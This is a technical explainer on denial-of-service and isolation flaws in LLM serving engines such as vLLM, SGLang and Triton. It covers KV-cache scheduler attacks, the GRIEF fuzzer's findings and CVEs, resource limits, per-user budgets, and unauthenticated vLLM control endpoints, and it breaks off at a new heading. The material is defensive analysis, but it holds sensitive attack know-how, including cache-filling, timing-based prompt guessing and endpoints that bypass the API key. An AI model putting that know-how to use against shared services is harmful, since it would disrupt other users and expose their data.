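### How continuous batching shares a GPU

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The time to first token is how long the user waits before the answer begins.

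Older servers collected requests into a batch and finished all of them before starting the next batch. Suppose a decoding step takes 20 milliseconds and a batch contains three answers of 100 tokens and one of 4,000. The short answers are ready after 2 seconds, but new requests wait 80 seconds for the long one to finish. With continuous batching, the three short requests leave the batch after 2 seconds and new ones take their places at the next step. The long request occupies one of the four places for 80 seconds but doesn't block other requests, as long as the GPU has enough memory.

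### How much memory each token needs

For each token it has processed, the model stores a key and a value, two sets of numbers, in every layer. Most models divide them into several heads, which work in parallel. The size of the KV cache per token is therefore

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and two-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, of cache per token. A request of 131,072 tokens takes up 40 GiB, while a conversation of 2,048 tokens takes up 640 MiB. A server with 160 GiB for its cache could hold 256 such conversations or four of the long requests.

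The formula assumes that every layer uses all earlier tokens. vLLM's *Hybrid KV Cache Manager* describes models in which some layers use only the most recent tokens, so the engine can keep a smaller cache.

vLLM divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, which take up 5 MiB each in this example. A request receives more blocks as its answer grows, so the engine doesn't have to reserve 40 GiB for an answer that may turn out to be short. But the engine has to admit requests without knowing how long they will become, and together they can outgrow the memory.

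### What the scheduler does when the cache is full

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, describe how vLLM handles a full cache. New requests wait in a queue in order of arrival. The scheduler checks whether the first one fits into the free blocks, and if it doesn't, the scheduler stops there. With 100 free blocks, the queue might look like this:

| Place in the queue | Blocks needed | Would fit | Admitted |
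|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | no | no |
| 2 | 10 | yes | no |
| 3 | 5 | yes | no |

This rule prevents a steady stream of small requests from keeping a large one waiting forever. However, it also lets one large request delay every request behind it, a problem called head-of-line blocking.

Running requests continue to grow. If one needs another block and none is free, the scheduler evicts the most recently admitted request and puts it at the front of the queue. Older versions of vLLM copied the evicted request's cache to main memory and back. Newer versions discard the cache and later recompute it from the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

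Part of this recomputation grows with the square of the request's length, so restoring a request of 32,000 tokens can take up to 16 times as much work as restoring one of 8,000. Optimizations reduce this in practice, but when the cache is almost full, a request that needs one more block can still force the engine to recompute thousands of tokens from another user's request.

### Why long answers alone delay others little

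Wang and colleagues first tested whether the output-lengthening attacks from the previous section affect other users. They ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory and a batch size of 16. Even when LoopLLM prompts made up 50% to 75% of the requests, ordinary users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%. The time for each later token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

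The researchers calculate that, on average, one attack request delays another user's first token by at most

attack request's prefill time ÷ batch size

With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and a batch size of 16, this is 6.25 milliseconds. The formula does not include the length of the attacker's answer, because a longer answer only occupies its one place in the batch for longer.

Later tokens slow down slightly for a different reason. At every step, the GPUs read the cached keys and values of all active requests, and no request in the batch gets a new token until the step is complete. If four GPUs each read 3 terabytes per second, a request with 40 GiB of cached keys and values adds about 3.6 milliseconds to every step.

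The formula holds only while the server has free places and free memory. In the paper's main tests, the older attacks sometimes filled the memory, which delayed other users. The table shows the average time to first token in seconds. ExtendAttack is an older attack that provokes long reasoning, while Fill and Squeeze is the paper's own attack.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
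|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Engorgio caused no evictions and hardly any delay. LoopLLM caused more than 1,000 evictions on Qwen3-8B, and the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited at least 58 seconds for a first token. Long answers do little harm to other users until they fill the cache, so the paper's claim that such attacks are "largely ineffective" against modern engines is too broad.

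### Attacking the scheduler

Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker would do more damage by targeting the scheduler than by making each answer as long as possible. Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, first fills the shared cache so new requests have to wait. It then keeps the cache close to its limit, so the engine repeatedly evicts and restores requests. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can't see inside the server but can estimate how full the cache is from the timing of answers.

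The researchers used vLLM 0.11.2 with its default scheduling, simulated ordinary traffic and averaged each result over five runs. Their headline slowdown of 75 to 742 times comes from plain prompts on the first two models. On the third, the slowdown was 68 times.

The advantage over the older attacks varied a lot. Adding Fill and Squeeze to ExtendAttack increased the delay 42-fold on Qwen3-8B but by only about a fifth on the DeepSeek model, where ExtendAttack alone did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. Fill and Squeeze evidently helps most when the underlying attack would not fill the memory by itself.

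At the token prices the researchers assumed, every run of Fill and Squeeze in these tests cost less than a dollar. In a test based on real traffic records, the attack cost 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled much of the cache.

The hardware made the attack easier because it left little memory for the cache. Gemma3-12B's weights take up about 24 GB at two bytes each, and the researchers let vLLM use 90% of the 48 GB card, so less than 20 GB remained. When they spread a model over more GPUs without strengthening the attack, the delay was considerably shorter with four GPUs than with two, and the attack failed with eight. A larger server therefore makes the attack more expensive, although someone willing to pay could send more requests. The researchers did not attack any public service.

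A scheduler that lets small requests overtake a blocked one avoids most of the waiting, but it may leave long requests waiting instead. Per-user quotas on cache space also weaken the attack, unless the attacker can get around them by opening more accounts.

### Fuzzing with timed sets of requests

Fill and Squeeze exploits a scheduler that works as designed, but other failures are programming errors that appear only when several requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a tool that looks for these errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs and looking for failures. Most fuzzers vary one file or request at a time, but GRIEF varies a timed set of requests, which the researchers call a trace.

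A trace specifies when each client sends a request, waits, cancels or disconnects. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of several traces. It monitors response times, memory use and the KV cache. If a trace causes unusual behaviour or puts the server under heavy pressure, GRIEF keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

The tool looks for three kinds of evidence:

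- **Visible behaviour.** After each trace, it checks for crashes, stalls, very slow first tokens, damaged answers and cache memory that the server has failed to release.
- **Different answers to the same prompt.** It replays a suspicious trace with settings that should always produce the same answer, and compares the results.
- **Misuse of cache blocks.** Where the engine reports its cache events, GRIEF checks whether a block has ended up with the wrong request. It reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

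When two answers differ, GRIEF checks the first token that changed. It ignores the case if the original token was almost as likely as the new one during the replay, because a tiny rounding difference could have changed the choice. For example, it would probably ignore a change between tokens with probabilities of 41% and 40%, but report one between 95% and 0.1%.

The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving engine, for eight hours each. They used a model with only half a billion parameters so they could test many traces quickly.

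| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or mixing between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

The table adds up to 13 findings, but the paper's abstract gives 15, with no explanation for the difference. Both give ten as confirmed, meaning that the developers reproduced the bug and accepted it as real. In July 2026, the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* gave a total of 16, still with ten confirmed, and the number with CVEs had risen from two to four.

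Zhao and colleagues then studied one failure of each type in more detail. They withheld the exact requests that trigger the failures.

### One client that starved eight others

In the slowdown experiment, eight clients used a vLLM server on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. A ninth client then sent valid requests one at a time for 47 minutes.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that received a first token | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
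| Median time to first token | 12.1 ms | 18.8 s | 12.2 ms |

The eight clients received all 16 first tokens early in the attack and none for the rest of it. The paper reports a 1,361-fold slowdown, but its medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the harm because they include only requests that received a first token. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the ninth client stopped.

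The attacking requests added work on the CPU, in the loop that schedules requests and sends work to the GPU. The operating system kept interrupting that loop, leaving the GPU idle. Neither a full cache nor a queue behind a slow request was the cause. A fairer scheduling rule would not have helped, because the scheduler was not running during the interruptions.

Zhao and colleagues argue that using a small model on a fast GPU strengthens their evidence because the server was not already overloaded. That is a valid point, but a small model also exaggerates the relative slowdown. If the GPU needs 2 milliseconds per step and the interference adds 200, the step takes 101 times as long. With a large model that needs 40 milliseconds, it takes only 6 times as long. The added wait is the same in both cases, so a larger model would not necessarily protect users from waiting minutes for an answer.

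The experiment used one machine, and a server with more processor cores might be affected less. The result shows that this kind of starvation is possible, but not how common it would be on commercial services.

### Valid requests that crash the engine together

The crash affected SGLang servers that offer LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a shared model for different tasks or customers. GRIEF found it in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 attempts. Replaying the trace crashed a newly started server in about ten seconds.

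SGLang accepted each request in the trace when that request arrived alone. But under a particular mix of load, the scheduler's record of the adapters in use no longer matched the adapters that were loaded. The engine then built an invalid batch, an assertion failed, and the process stopped. It had completed other requests normally in the meantime, so the logs contained little evidence of what caused the crash. A developer would need a recording of the requests and their timing to find the cause.

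vLLM had a comparable flaw in speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast drafter guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, a valid combination of requests could make the engine produce a token number equal to the size of the vocabulary. Because numbering starts at zero, that is one more than the highest valid number. The engine turned it into −1 and fed it back to the drafter. The number then reached the embedding lookup, where a device-side assertion stopped the worker and ended everyone's requests.

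OSV's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.5, and the developers fixed it in version 0.24.0. A bounds check on the client's tokens could not have caught the bad index, because the engine created it later.

### CVE-2026-7141 and answers that change

A crash is at least easy to notice. The third experiment concerned requests that seemed to change other users' answers without causing an error.

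Zyz3366 (2026) reported in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* that vLLM did not clear cache blocks before giving them to another request, so the new request could read leftover data. One user's conversation could then influence another's answer or even appear in it word for word. Zyz3366 submitted the report to a vulnerability database and cited an issue in vLLM's bug tracker.

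Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-8B and school mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request and ten times alongside a request that triggers the bug. One problem asks for the total of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. Alongside the triggering request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten runs, though its explanation still read fluently.

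In another, weaker example, the model calculated the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. The grading program took the last number in the unfinished text, 40, as the model's answer.

In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141* still recommended the proposed patch for the vulnerability. The official record changed in August. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the flaw as disputed and notes that the patch did not fix it. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the dispute in late October.

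An unnamed third party quoted in the record attributes the changed answers to rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPU kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests affect the batch size, so they can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

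One of Zhao and colleagues' own tests fits the rounding explanation well. They ran it with three unrelated triggering prompts (the original and two replacements), and the altered answers were identical to the last bit. If the model had been reading another request's leftover data, different prompts should usually have produced different answers. The test suggests that the triggering request's timing and size mattered but its content did not. Ten identical results are also consistent with rounding, since the same batch sizes produce the same rounding each time.

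Some evidence counts against rounding. GRIEF's probability test should have filtered out rounding differences, and the developers had confirmed the bug. Answers also stayed stable alongside an ordinary request, though that request may have changed the batch sizes. Rounding still seems the more likely explanation for the published examples, but that doesn't settle the six other findings of corrupted state.

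vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that keeps answers the same regardless of batch size or order. If another request still changes the answers with this setting on, ordinary rounding can't be the cause.

The University of Maryland also says that GRIEF found cases where one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The paper's examples show only changed answers, so this claim must be based on other findings.

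vLLM has had a real leak between users in the same batch, which nobody appears to dispute. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* describes an integer overflow in a GPU kernel that could make it read another user's data. A user could then receive part or all of someone else's result. The overflow occurred when the kernel multiplied a position in the batch by the width of a layer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 5.3, with high harm to confidentiality but a difficult attack. The developers fixed it in version 0.27.0.

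### Why checking each request is not enough

Validation that checks one request at a time would have accepted every request in GRIEF's experiments, because each was valid and the failure depended on what else the server was doing.

A filter can't practically list every dangerous combination of requests, because twenty kinds of request can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each group can arrive with many timings. Limits on individual requests still help because they reduce the load one client can add. Turning off unused features also helps, since the SGLang crash requires adapters and the vLLM crash requires speculative decoding.

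The engine also has to check the batches it builds. Before each step, it can check that the adapters a batch needs are loaded and that every token ID is within the vocabulary. Kernels should compute positions in the combined batch with integers wide enough for the largest batch the engine allows. If a check fails, the engine should return an error for the affected requests instead of halting, as long as the rest of its state is still sound.

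Detecting starvation requires a different test, because no single value is wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the process kept running and reported no errors, so a health check that tested only whether it was running would probably have passed for all 47 minutes. An operator could instead send a short prompt at regular intervals and measure the time to the first token.

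## Size limits, time limits and isolation

An inference server can reject a harmful request at several points between the network and the GPU. Rejecting it early wastes little work, but the first components to handle a request have the least information about it. For instance, a proxy can count the bytes in an uploaded image file but can't determine how much memory the decoded image will need.

| Where | Typical defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
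|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | List of allowed endpoints, body size, request rate | Calls to control functions, huge uploads, floods of requests | Small requests that expand or take long to compute |
| Request parser | Minimum and maximum for each number | False shapes, huge values of n | Large contents in compressed files |
| Decoder | Maximum pixels, duration and expanded bytes | Decompression bombs, oversized sparse tensors | Ordinary text that leads to a long answer |
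| Scheduler | Token caps, user budgets, queue limits | One user taking most of the GPU | Crashes, and attackers with many accounts |
| Kernel | Bounds checks | Out-of-bounds reads and writes | Valid work that takes too long |
| Process | Memory limit, few permissions, restart | The spread of a crash or takeover | The loss of every request in that process |

Bounds checks add little overhead when they apply only to outside data, and the tensors determine the right bounds. Most of the other limits depend on the operator's hardware and customers, so a developer can only guess at a good default.

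### vLLM's limits and their defaults

vLLM's security guide lists these limits, which the operator can change:

| What it limits | Default | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Download of one media file | 256 MB | A client's link can lead to a file of any size |
| Compressed audio file | 25 MB | Rejects large files before decoding starts |
| Decoded image | 178,956,970 pixels | A small file can contain a huge picture |
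| Length of decoded audio | 600 seconds | A small file can contain hours of sound |
| Memory for decoded audio | 256 MiB | A false sample rate can hide the real length |
| Memory for expanded embeddings | 2 GiB | A sparse tensor can declare any shape |
| Answers per prompt (n) | 16,384 | Memory, processor and GPU use grow with n |

The server counts a download's bytes as they arrive and stops the download once they exceed the limit, so it never holds the whole of an oversized file. It applies the image and embedding limits before allocating memory for the result.

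The pixel limit matches Pillow's built-in limit and allows a square image about 13,377 pixels on each side. The guide's estimate for an image that size is about 680 MB, which works out to four bytes per pixel. The 20,000 by 20,000 pixel image in the earlier example is more than twice the limit.

After decoding audio, the server limits both its duration and its size in memory, because the duration is calculated from a sample rate that the client controls. Suppose a file contains 1.44 billion samples, which is more than eight hours of sound at 48,000 samples per second. If its header gives a rate of 4.8 million, the calculated duration is only 300 seconds, which is within the duration limit. But the samples need 5.76 GB at four bytes each, so the memory limit rejects the file. A ten-minute mono recording at 48,000 samples per second with a correct header needs about 115 MB and passes both limits.

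The 2 GiB embedding limit allows a very long prompt of 131,072 tokens when the hidden size is 4,096 and each number takes four bytes. It stops the 400 GB tensor in the earlier example but not the 1.6 GB one. Twenty clients who each send a tensor just under the limit can still make the server allocate almost 40 GiB, so the operator also has to limit how many requests the server decodes at once.

Setting any media or embedding limit to zero disables it. An earlier version of vLLM's guide includes the limit on n but none of these, so operators of older versions may not have them.

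### Why the default for n is so high

vLLM suggests lowering the maximum for n to a value such as 64 or 128 on public servers, far below the default of 16,384. With answers of 500 tokens and a GPU that generates 2,000 tokens per second, the difference is large:

| Maximum n | Output tokens | GPU time for one request |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32,000 | 16 seconds |
| 128 | 64,000 | 32 seconds |
| 16,384 | 8,192,000 | 68 minutes |

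The limit exists because copies of a request could fill the server's memory. The default of 16,384 copies prevents this, since at 2 KB each they need only about 34 MB, but it hardly limits GPU time.

The guide doesn't explain the default, but it has plausible reasons. Some people run vLLM privately and generate thousands of answers to one prompt, for example to train a model on the best ones. A default of 64 would break their programs when they upgrade, and they would complain at once. A limit that is too high produces no error message, so the operator of a public server may notice it only during an attack. Developers therefore hear mostly from people a strict default would hurt.

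A strict default with a clearly named setting for private use would be better. vLLM already does this with prompt embeddings, which a server refuses unless its operator turns them on. Until the default changes, operators of public servers should lower it.

### Four ways to limit time

A wall-clock timeout ends a request a fixed time after it arrives. It is simple and covers every stage, but the amount of work it allows depends on how busy the server is. At 50 tokens per second, a 60-second timeout allows an answer of 3,000 tokens. If an attack slows the server to 10 tokens per second, the same timeout cuts off honest users' answers after 600 tokens. The operator has to set the timeout long enough for a busy server, which lets requests do too much work when the server is quiet.

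A queue timeout limits only the wait before processing starts. It saves the server from working on requests whose users have given up. NVIDIA's *Batchers* describes how Triton can reject or defer a request that has waited too long, and how an operator can set a maximum queue size. A server that finishes four requests per second, for users who will wait 30 seconds, needs a queue of about 120 places, because any request further back would expire before its turn.

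Operators have to turn on the timeout and the queue size limit. Triton Inference Server's *Dynamic Batcher*, which documents a tool for configuring Triton, lists zero as the default for both. Zero must mean "no limit" here, since a queue that couldn't hold any requests would be useless.

A token cap ends an answer after a fixed number of tokens. Unlike a timeout, it has the same effect on a busy server as on a quiet one. It doesn't limit the work of processing the prompt, so a client can send a very long prompt with a cap of one token and still occupy the GPU. It also applies to each answer separately, so the total number of generated tokens still depends on n, the number of answers requested.

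Shumailov and colleagues proposed an energy cut-off to stop their sponge examples. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy it uses on natural inputs and chooses a threshold. If an input exceeds the threshold, the system stops processing it and returns an error. In their German translation test, normal inputs used 28 joules and the attack used about 31 times as much. A threshold of 140 joules would have limited the attack to 5 times the normal amount.

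They did not test the cut-off, and it would be hard to apply to a shared server. A GPU reports only its total power use, so an operator who uses continuous batching can't measure the energy of one request. The operator also has to calibrate the threshold on the machine that will run the model, because the researchers sometimes measured differences of up to tenfold between servers with similar configurations. The cut-off suits a phone that runs one input at a time better than a cloud service.

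Returning an error message is not safe in every system. A self-driving car can't just stop processing camera images, so Shumailov and colleagues say designers must plan for the slowest possible input and provide a fallback, such as slowing the car to a stop.

### When a time limit doesn't work

A timer can fail because it is just another task on the same event loop as the work it is supposed to stop. Suppose the server compiles a client's regular expression directly in the loop:

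| Time | Event loop | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts compiling | Set for 5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | Still compiling | Due, but has to wait |
| 90 seconds | Finishes compiling | Runs, 85 seconds late |

If the compilation never ends, the timer never fires. A timer would not have fired with vLLM's n flaw either, because the copying loop blocked everything else until the operating system killed the process. Moving the work to another thread frees the event loop, so the timer fires and the client gets an error. But the work continues, because Python has no safe way to stop a running thread. Only a separate process keeps the event loop free and also lets the server stop the work, by killing the process.

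In the second kind of failure, the timer fires but the GPU keeps working. When a proxy's timeout expires, the proxy closes the connection, and each later component then has to notice and stop. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation* describes where this could go wrong in Triton as of April 2024:

- Clients could cancel through gRPC or through the C interface for programs that embed Triton. Among the gRPC clients, only the Python one supported it.
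- Triton checked for cancellation at certain points, such as between the steps of a chain of models. It stopped checking once it had passed a request to its rate limiter.
- Once a backend had started on a request, stopping was up to the backend. For the Python backend, the author of each model had to write the check.

Baseten, a model-hosting company, similarly tells its customers to handle cancellation in the model's own code, which for vLLM means calling the engine's abort function. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes a newer system, Dynamo, that can cancel in-progress requests across several workers.

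A timeout without cancellation can make an overload worse. Suppose a request takes 320 seconds to answer, and the client gives up and retries every 30 seconds. If the server doesn't cancel the abandoned requests, it will be working on eleven copies of the same request after five minutes, and the client will never receive an answer. An attacker can cause this on purpose without keeping any connections open.

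Even an engine that handles cancellation can't normally interrupt a GPU kernel, so it has to wait for the current step to finish. That wait is only milliseconds while a language model generates tokens, but it can be much longer for a model that does all its work in one pass.

A request can also crash the server before it times out. An out-of-bounds write or a failed assertion takes far less than a second. Running out of memory takes longer, but a request that uses another 4 GB every second will exhaust 64 GB of free memory in 16 seconds, before a 30-second timeout takes effect. Time limits protect against slow requests, but the server needs separate limits for memory.

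### Charging each request to a budget

Limits on the number of requests don't account for how much work each one causes. *ReasoningBomb* simulated an attack on a server with eight A100 GPUs. Attack prompts made up at most a tenth of the requests, but they took most of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the server completed. For example, if one request in ten takes nine times as long as the others, the ordinary ones get 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 9), or half, of the server's time. The simulation handled requests one at a time, which probably exaggerates the delay compared with continuous batching, but the attacker's share of the work would be similar.

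Charging by estimated cost closes this gap. One possible formula is

cost = prompt tokens + 4 × number of answers × output cap

The factor of 4 assumes that generating a token takes four times as much GPU time as reading one. An operator would measure the real ratio. Each user has a budget, which the server refills at a steady rate up to a maximum.

```
function admit(user, prompt_tokens, output_cap, n):
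    if prompt_tokens < 1 or prompt_tokens > MAX_PROMPT:
        return error("prompt length out of range")
    if output_cap < 1 or output_cap > MAX_OUTPUT:
        return error("output cap out of range")
    if n < 1 or n > MAX_N:
        return error("number of answers out of range")
    cost = prompt_tokens + 4 × n × output_cap
    lock user.budget:
        refill(user.budget)
        if cost > user.budget.balance:
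            return error("budget exceeded")
        user.budget.balance = user.budget.balance − cost
    return cost
```

Suppose the budget has a maximum of 100,000 units, refills by 1,000 per second and currently contains 60,000. The user sends two requests in quick succession:

| | Summarize a report | Continue a short text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 2,000 | 50 |
| Output cap | 1,000 | 4,000 |
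| Number of answers | 2 | 64 |
| Cost | 2,000 + 4 × 2 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 50 + 4 × 64 × 4,000 = 1,024,050 |
| Balance before | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |

The server refuses the request with the much shorter prompt. That request would use more than a full budget, so the server should return an error stating that waiting won't help.

The initial checks protect the budget as well as the engine. Without them, a negative n would give a negative cost, and subtracting that would add to the user's balance. The maximums also keep the product from overflowing. The lock prevents simultaneous requests from all spending the same balance. If the client omits the output cap, the server must set its own before calculating the cost.

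The rule deducts units for the longest answer the client allows, but most answers are shorter, so the server should return the difference afterwards. If the two summaries total 800 tokens, they actually use 2,000 + 4 × 800 = 5,200 units, and the user gets 4,800 units back.

The budget still affects some honest users. A hard mathematics question with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a cap of 32,000 requires 129,000 units, more than the maximum. The operator could raise the maximum without changing the refill rate. This would allow occasional long requests but not a constant stream.

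Budgets depend on knowing who the user is, because an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. In Wang and colleagues' attack on the KV cache, doing so kept up pressure on the cache despite per-account limits, but it did not get around limits on an organization, a payment method or the whole service. By default, vLLM 0.11.2 did not limit each user's share of the cache. Wang and colleagues also suggest briefly delaying output to hide the timing that their attacker relies on.

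A budget also can't account for work that its formula leaves out. The client that starved eight others in the GRIEF experiment slowed the server by interfering with the CPU, and a token count would not have reflected that interference.

### Tests of defences under attack

*Chatter Attack* tested common defences on a simulated service. On its "RR" measure, where higher is worse, normal traffic scored 2.2 and the attack scored 17.4 with no defences in place.

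- A limit on output length reduced the score to 6.2, still almost three times the normal value.
- Limits on each user's request rate helped only a little.
- Blocking the attacker's network address gave some protection, but the score rose to 19.3 when the attacker kept changing addresses.
- Detecting repetitive answers or excessive reasoning reduced the score without returning it to normal.

These results support using caps rather than rate limits, but the simulated service remained usable during the attack. Average time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, a delay few people would notice.

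Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a turn of, for example, 1,024 tokens. When a request has used up its turn, the scheduler saves its state and puts it behind the others. The scheduler protected the larger of their two servers, which had collapsed without it. The detector for repetitive answers only delayed the collapse, and it slowed the server from the start because it had to inspect every answer.

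The scheduler harmed legitimate long requests. A 16,000-token answer needs 16 turns, with 15 waits between them. If each wait lasts 20 seconds, the waits add five minutes, about as long as it takes to generate the answer at 50 tokens per second. Li and colleagues report that the scheduler frequently interrupted requests to solve mathematical problems and to plan a robot's actions. They describe the scheduler inconsistently, as pausing a long request in one passage and ending it in another. If it ended them, the test measured the effect of an output cap, and the harm to long answers was greater than a delay.

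The scheduler remained vulnerable to several attackers at once. This is expected if every request gets an equal turn, because a user with fifty requests then gets fifty turns. Dividing turns equally among users, and then among each user's requests, would remove that advantage for anyone with a single account.

Li and colleagues consider output caps and compute metering last resorts, because they also restrict people with long tasks. This objection applies less to a budget with refunds, which restricts only users whose requests exceed their share, than to a low cap, which applies to everyone. A low cap is especially bad for reasoning models, which may reach it before writing any of the answer.

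Attacks that make a network produce fewer zeros have no comparable defence. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report experiments in which none of three techniques substantially reduced the effect without making the model less accurate. They also point out that a defence must use less energy than the attack adds. Sponge images raised energy use by only 1% to 3% in the original tests, so almost any check would use more energy than it saved.

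### Separate processes and restarts

Decoding and parsing are good candidates for a separate process because they handle complicated formats and don't need the GPU. The main server passes the file to a worker process and waits. The operating system limits the worker's memory and processor time, and the worker has no access to the network, the model or other users' data. If a malformed file crashes the worker, the server returns an error to one client and starts a new worker.

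The server must copy the decoded data between the processes, or share memory as Triton does. It must also check whatever the worker returns, since an attacker may have taken it over. Triton's separate process for Python models did not stop Wiz's attack, because the main server trusted the structures in shared memory.

The model itself is harder to divide among users, because continuous batching processes their requests together. An operator can give high-risk customers their own copy of the model, but each copy needs memory for all the weights.

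Restarting a process clears damaged memory but takes time. Loading 140 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, so an attacker who crashes the server as soon as it returns needs less than one request per minute to keep it down. Extra copies of the model don't help if the gateway automatically resends a failed request to the next copy, because a single malformed request can then crash every copy in turn. The gateway should therefore not automatically resend requests that were running when a server crashed, even though most of them were harmless.

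NVIDIA also recommends running Triton with as few privileges as possible. This limits what an attacker can do with a memory flaw, but it doesn't prevent the flaw.

### Networks and the limits of vLLM's API key

vLLM advises operators to put its machines on an isolated network and to block incoming connections to every port except the API server's. Traffic between the machines has no protection by default. vLLM's optional gRPC interface also has no authentication or encryption, and anyone who can reach it can run the model, pause it or start certain updates to its weights.

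Outgoing connections need limits too, because a client can send a link instead of a picture. The server might then download from a deliberately slow website or from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. An operator can restrict downloads to a list of approved domains and turn off redirects, which could otherwise lead from an approved domain to another address.

Many operators probably assume that setting an API key protects the whole server. The key covers only addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. The rest stay open:

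| Group | Examples | What someone without the key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | `/invocations`, `/score`, `/classify` | Use the model |
| Control | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | Stop the service, cancel other users' requests, change the model |
| Utilities | `/tokenize`, `/detokenize`, `/load` | Occupy the processor, see how busy the server is |

The scoring function requires the key at `/v1/score` but not at `/score`. The control functions exist only on servers that generate text. Anyone who can reach such a server can pause it with a single request, without using a malformed tensor.

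The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected but later describes it as a way to bypass the key. The later passage is probably left over from an earlier version of vLLM's guide, which listed the endpoint as unprotected. Operators can avoid relying on either statement by using a proxy that allows only the endpoints their customers need. The proxy would also block any unprotected endpoints that a future version might add.

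The proxy can't separate users who share an engine. vLLM can save work by reusing the KV cache when two prompts begin with the same text. A client can therefore guess the start of another user's prompt and test the guess by seeing whether the first token arrives unusually fast. According to the vLLM project, timing distinguishes cached from uncached text almost perfectly after eight tokens. Giving each user a secret value, called a cache salt, prevents this, but the server then can't reuse the cache between users with different salts.

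Clients can also label a picture or recording with their own identifier so that the server doesn't have to process it again. If two clients use the same identifier for different pictures, both receive answers about whichever arrived first. vLLM leaves it to clients to choose identifiers that nobody can guess, which is risky on a shared server because an attacker can reuse someone else's. A gateway could replace each client's identifier with one that includes the account, so that two customers can't share a cache entry.

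### OWASP's guidance on unbounded consumption

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers language-model applications that let users run too much inference. The risks include denial of service, attackers running up the operator's bill ("denial of wallet"), and attackers copying a model by asking it a very large number of questions.

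This is a wider subject than overloaded servers, so several of its 15 measures don't help against malformed or expensive requests. Watermarking, for example, helps to detect unauthorized use of a model's answers. The most relevant measures compare with vLLM and Triton as follows:

| OWASP's advice | Available feature | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable limits on input size | vLLM's limits on media and embeddings | Lower values for public servers |
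| Limits on requests from one source | vLLM suggests rate limits in the proxy | Charging by cost |
| Timeouts for expensive operations | Triton's queue timeout | A limit on running time, with cancellation |
| Limits on queued actions | Triton's maximum queue size | Turning it on |
| Restricted network access | vLLM's list of approved domains | Writing the list, and setting up a firewall |

OWASP gives no numbers, which is understandable for advice that covers every kind of application. A more serious omission is that it doesn't say when to apply a size limit. vLLM had a 25 MB limit on audio uploads but read the whole file before applying it, so a developer could follow OWASP's advice on input size and still have that flaw. The guidance also describes rate limits as a number of requests, which is a poor measure of resource use for language models, although it separately recommends managing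 how much of the server's resources each user consumes.

It does include one useful measure that vLLM's security guide lacks, reducing the service gradually under heavy load. For instance, when the queue grows, an operator could lower the output cap for free accounts from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 and keep the normal cap for paying customers. Some answers would end early, but people with short questions could still use the service during an attack.

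## How these flaws are found, fixed and exploited

Limits and isolation reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws. Researchers look for these flaws mostly by fuzzing, the method GRIEF uses.

### How a fuzzer tests a kernel

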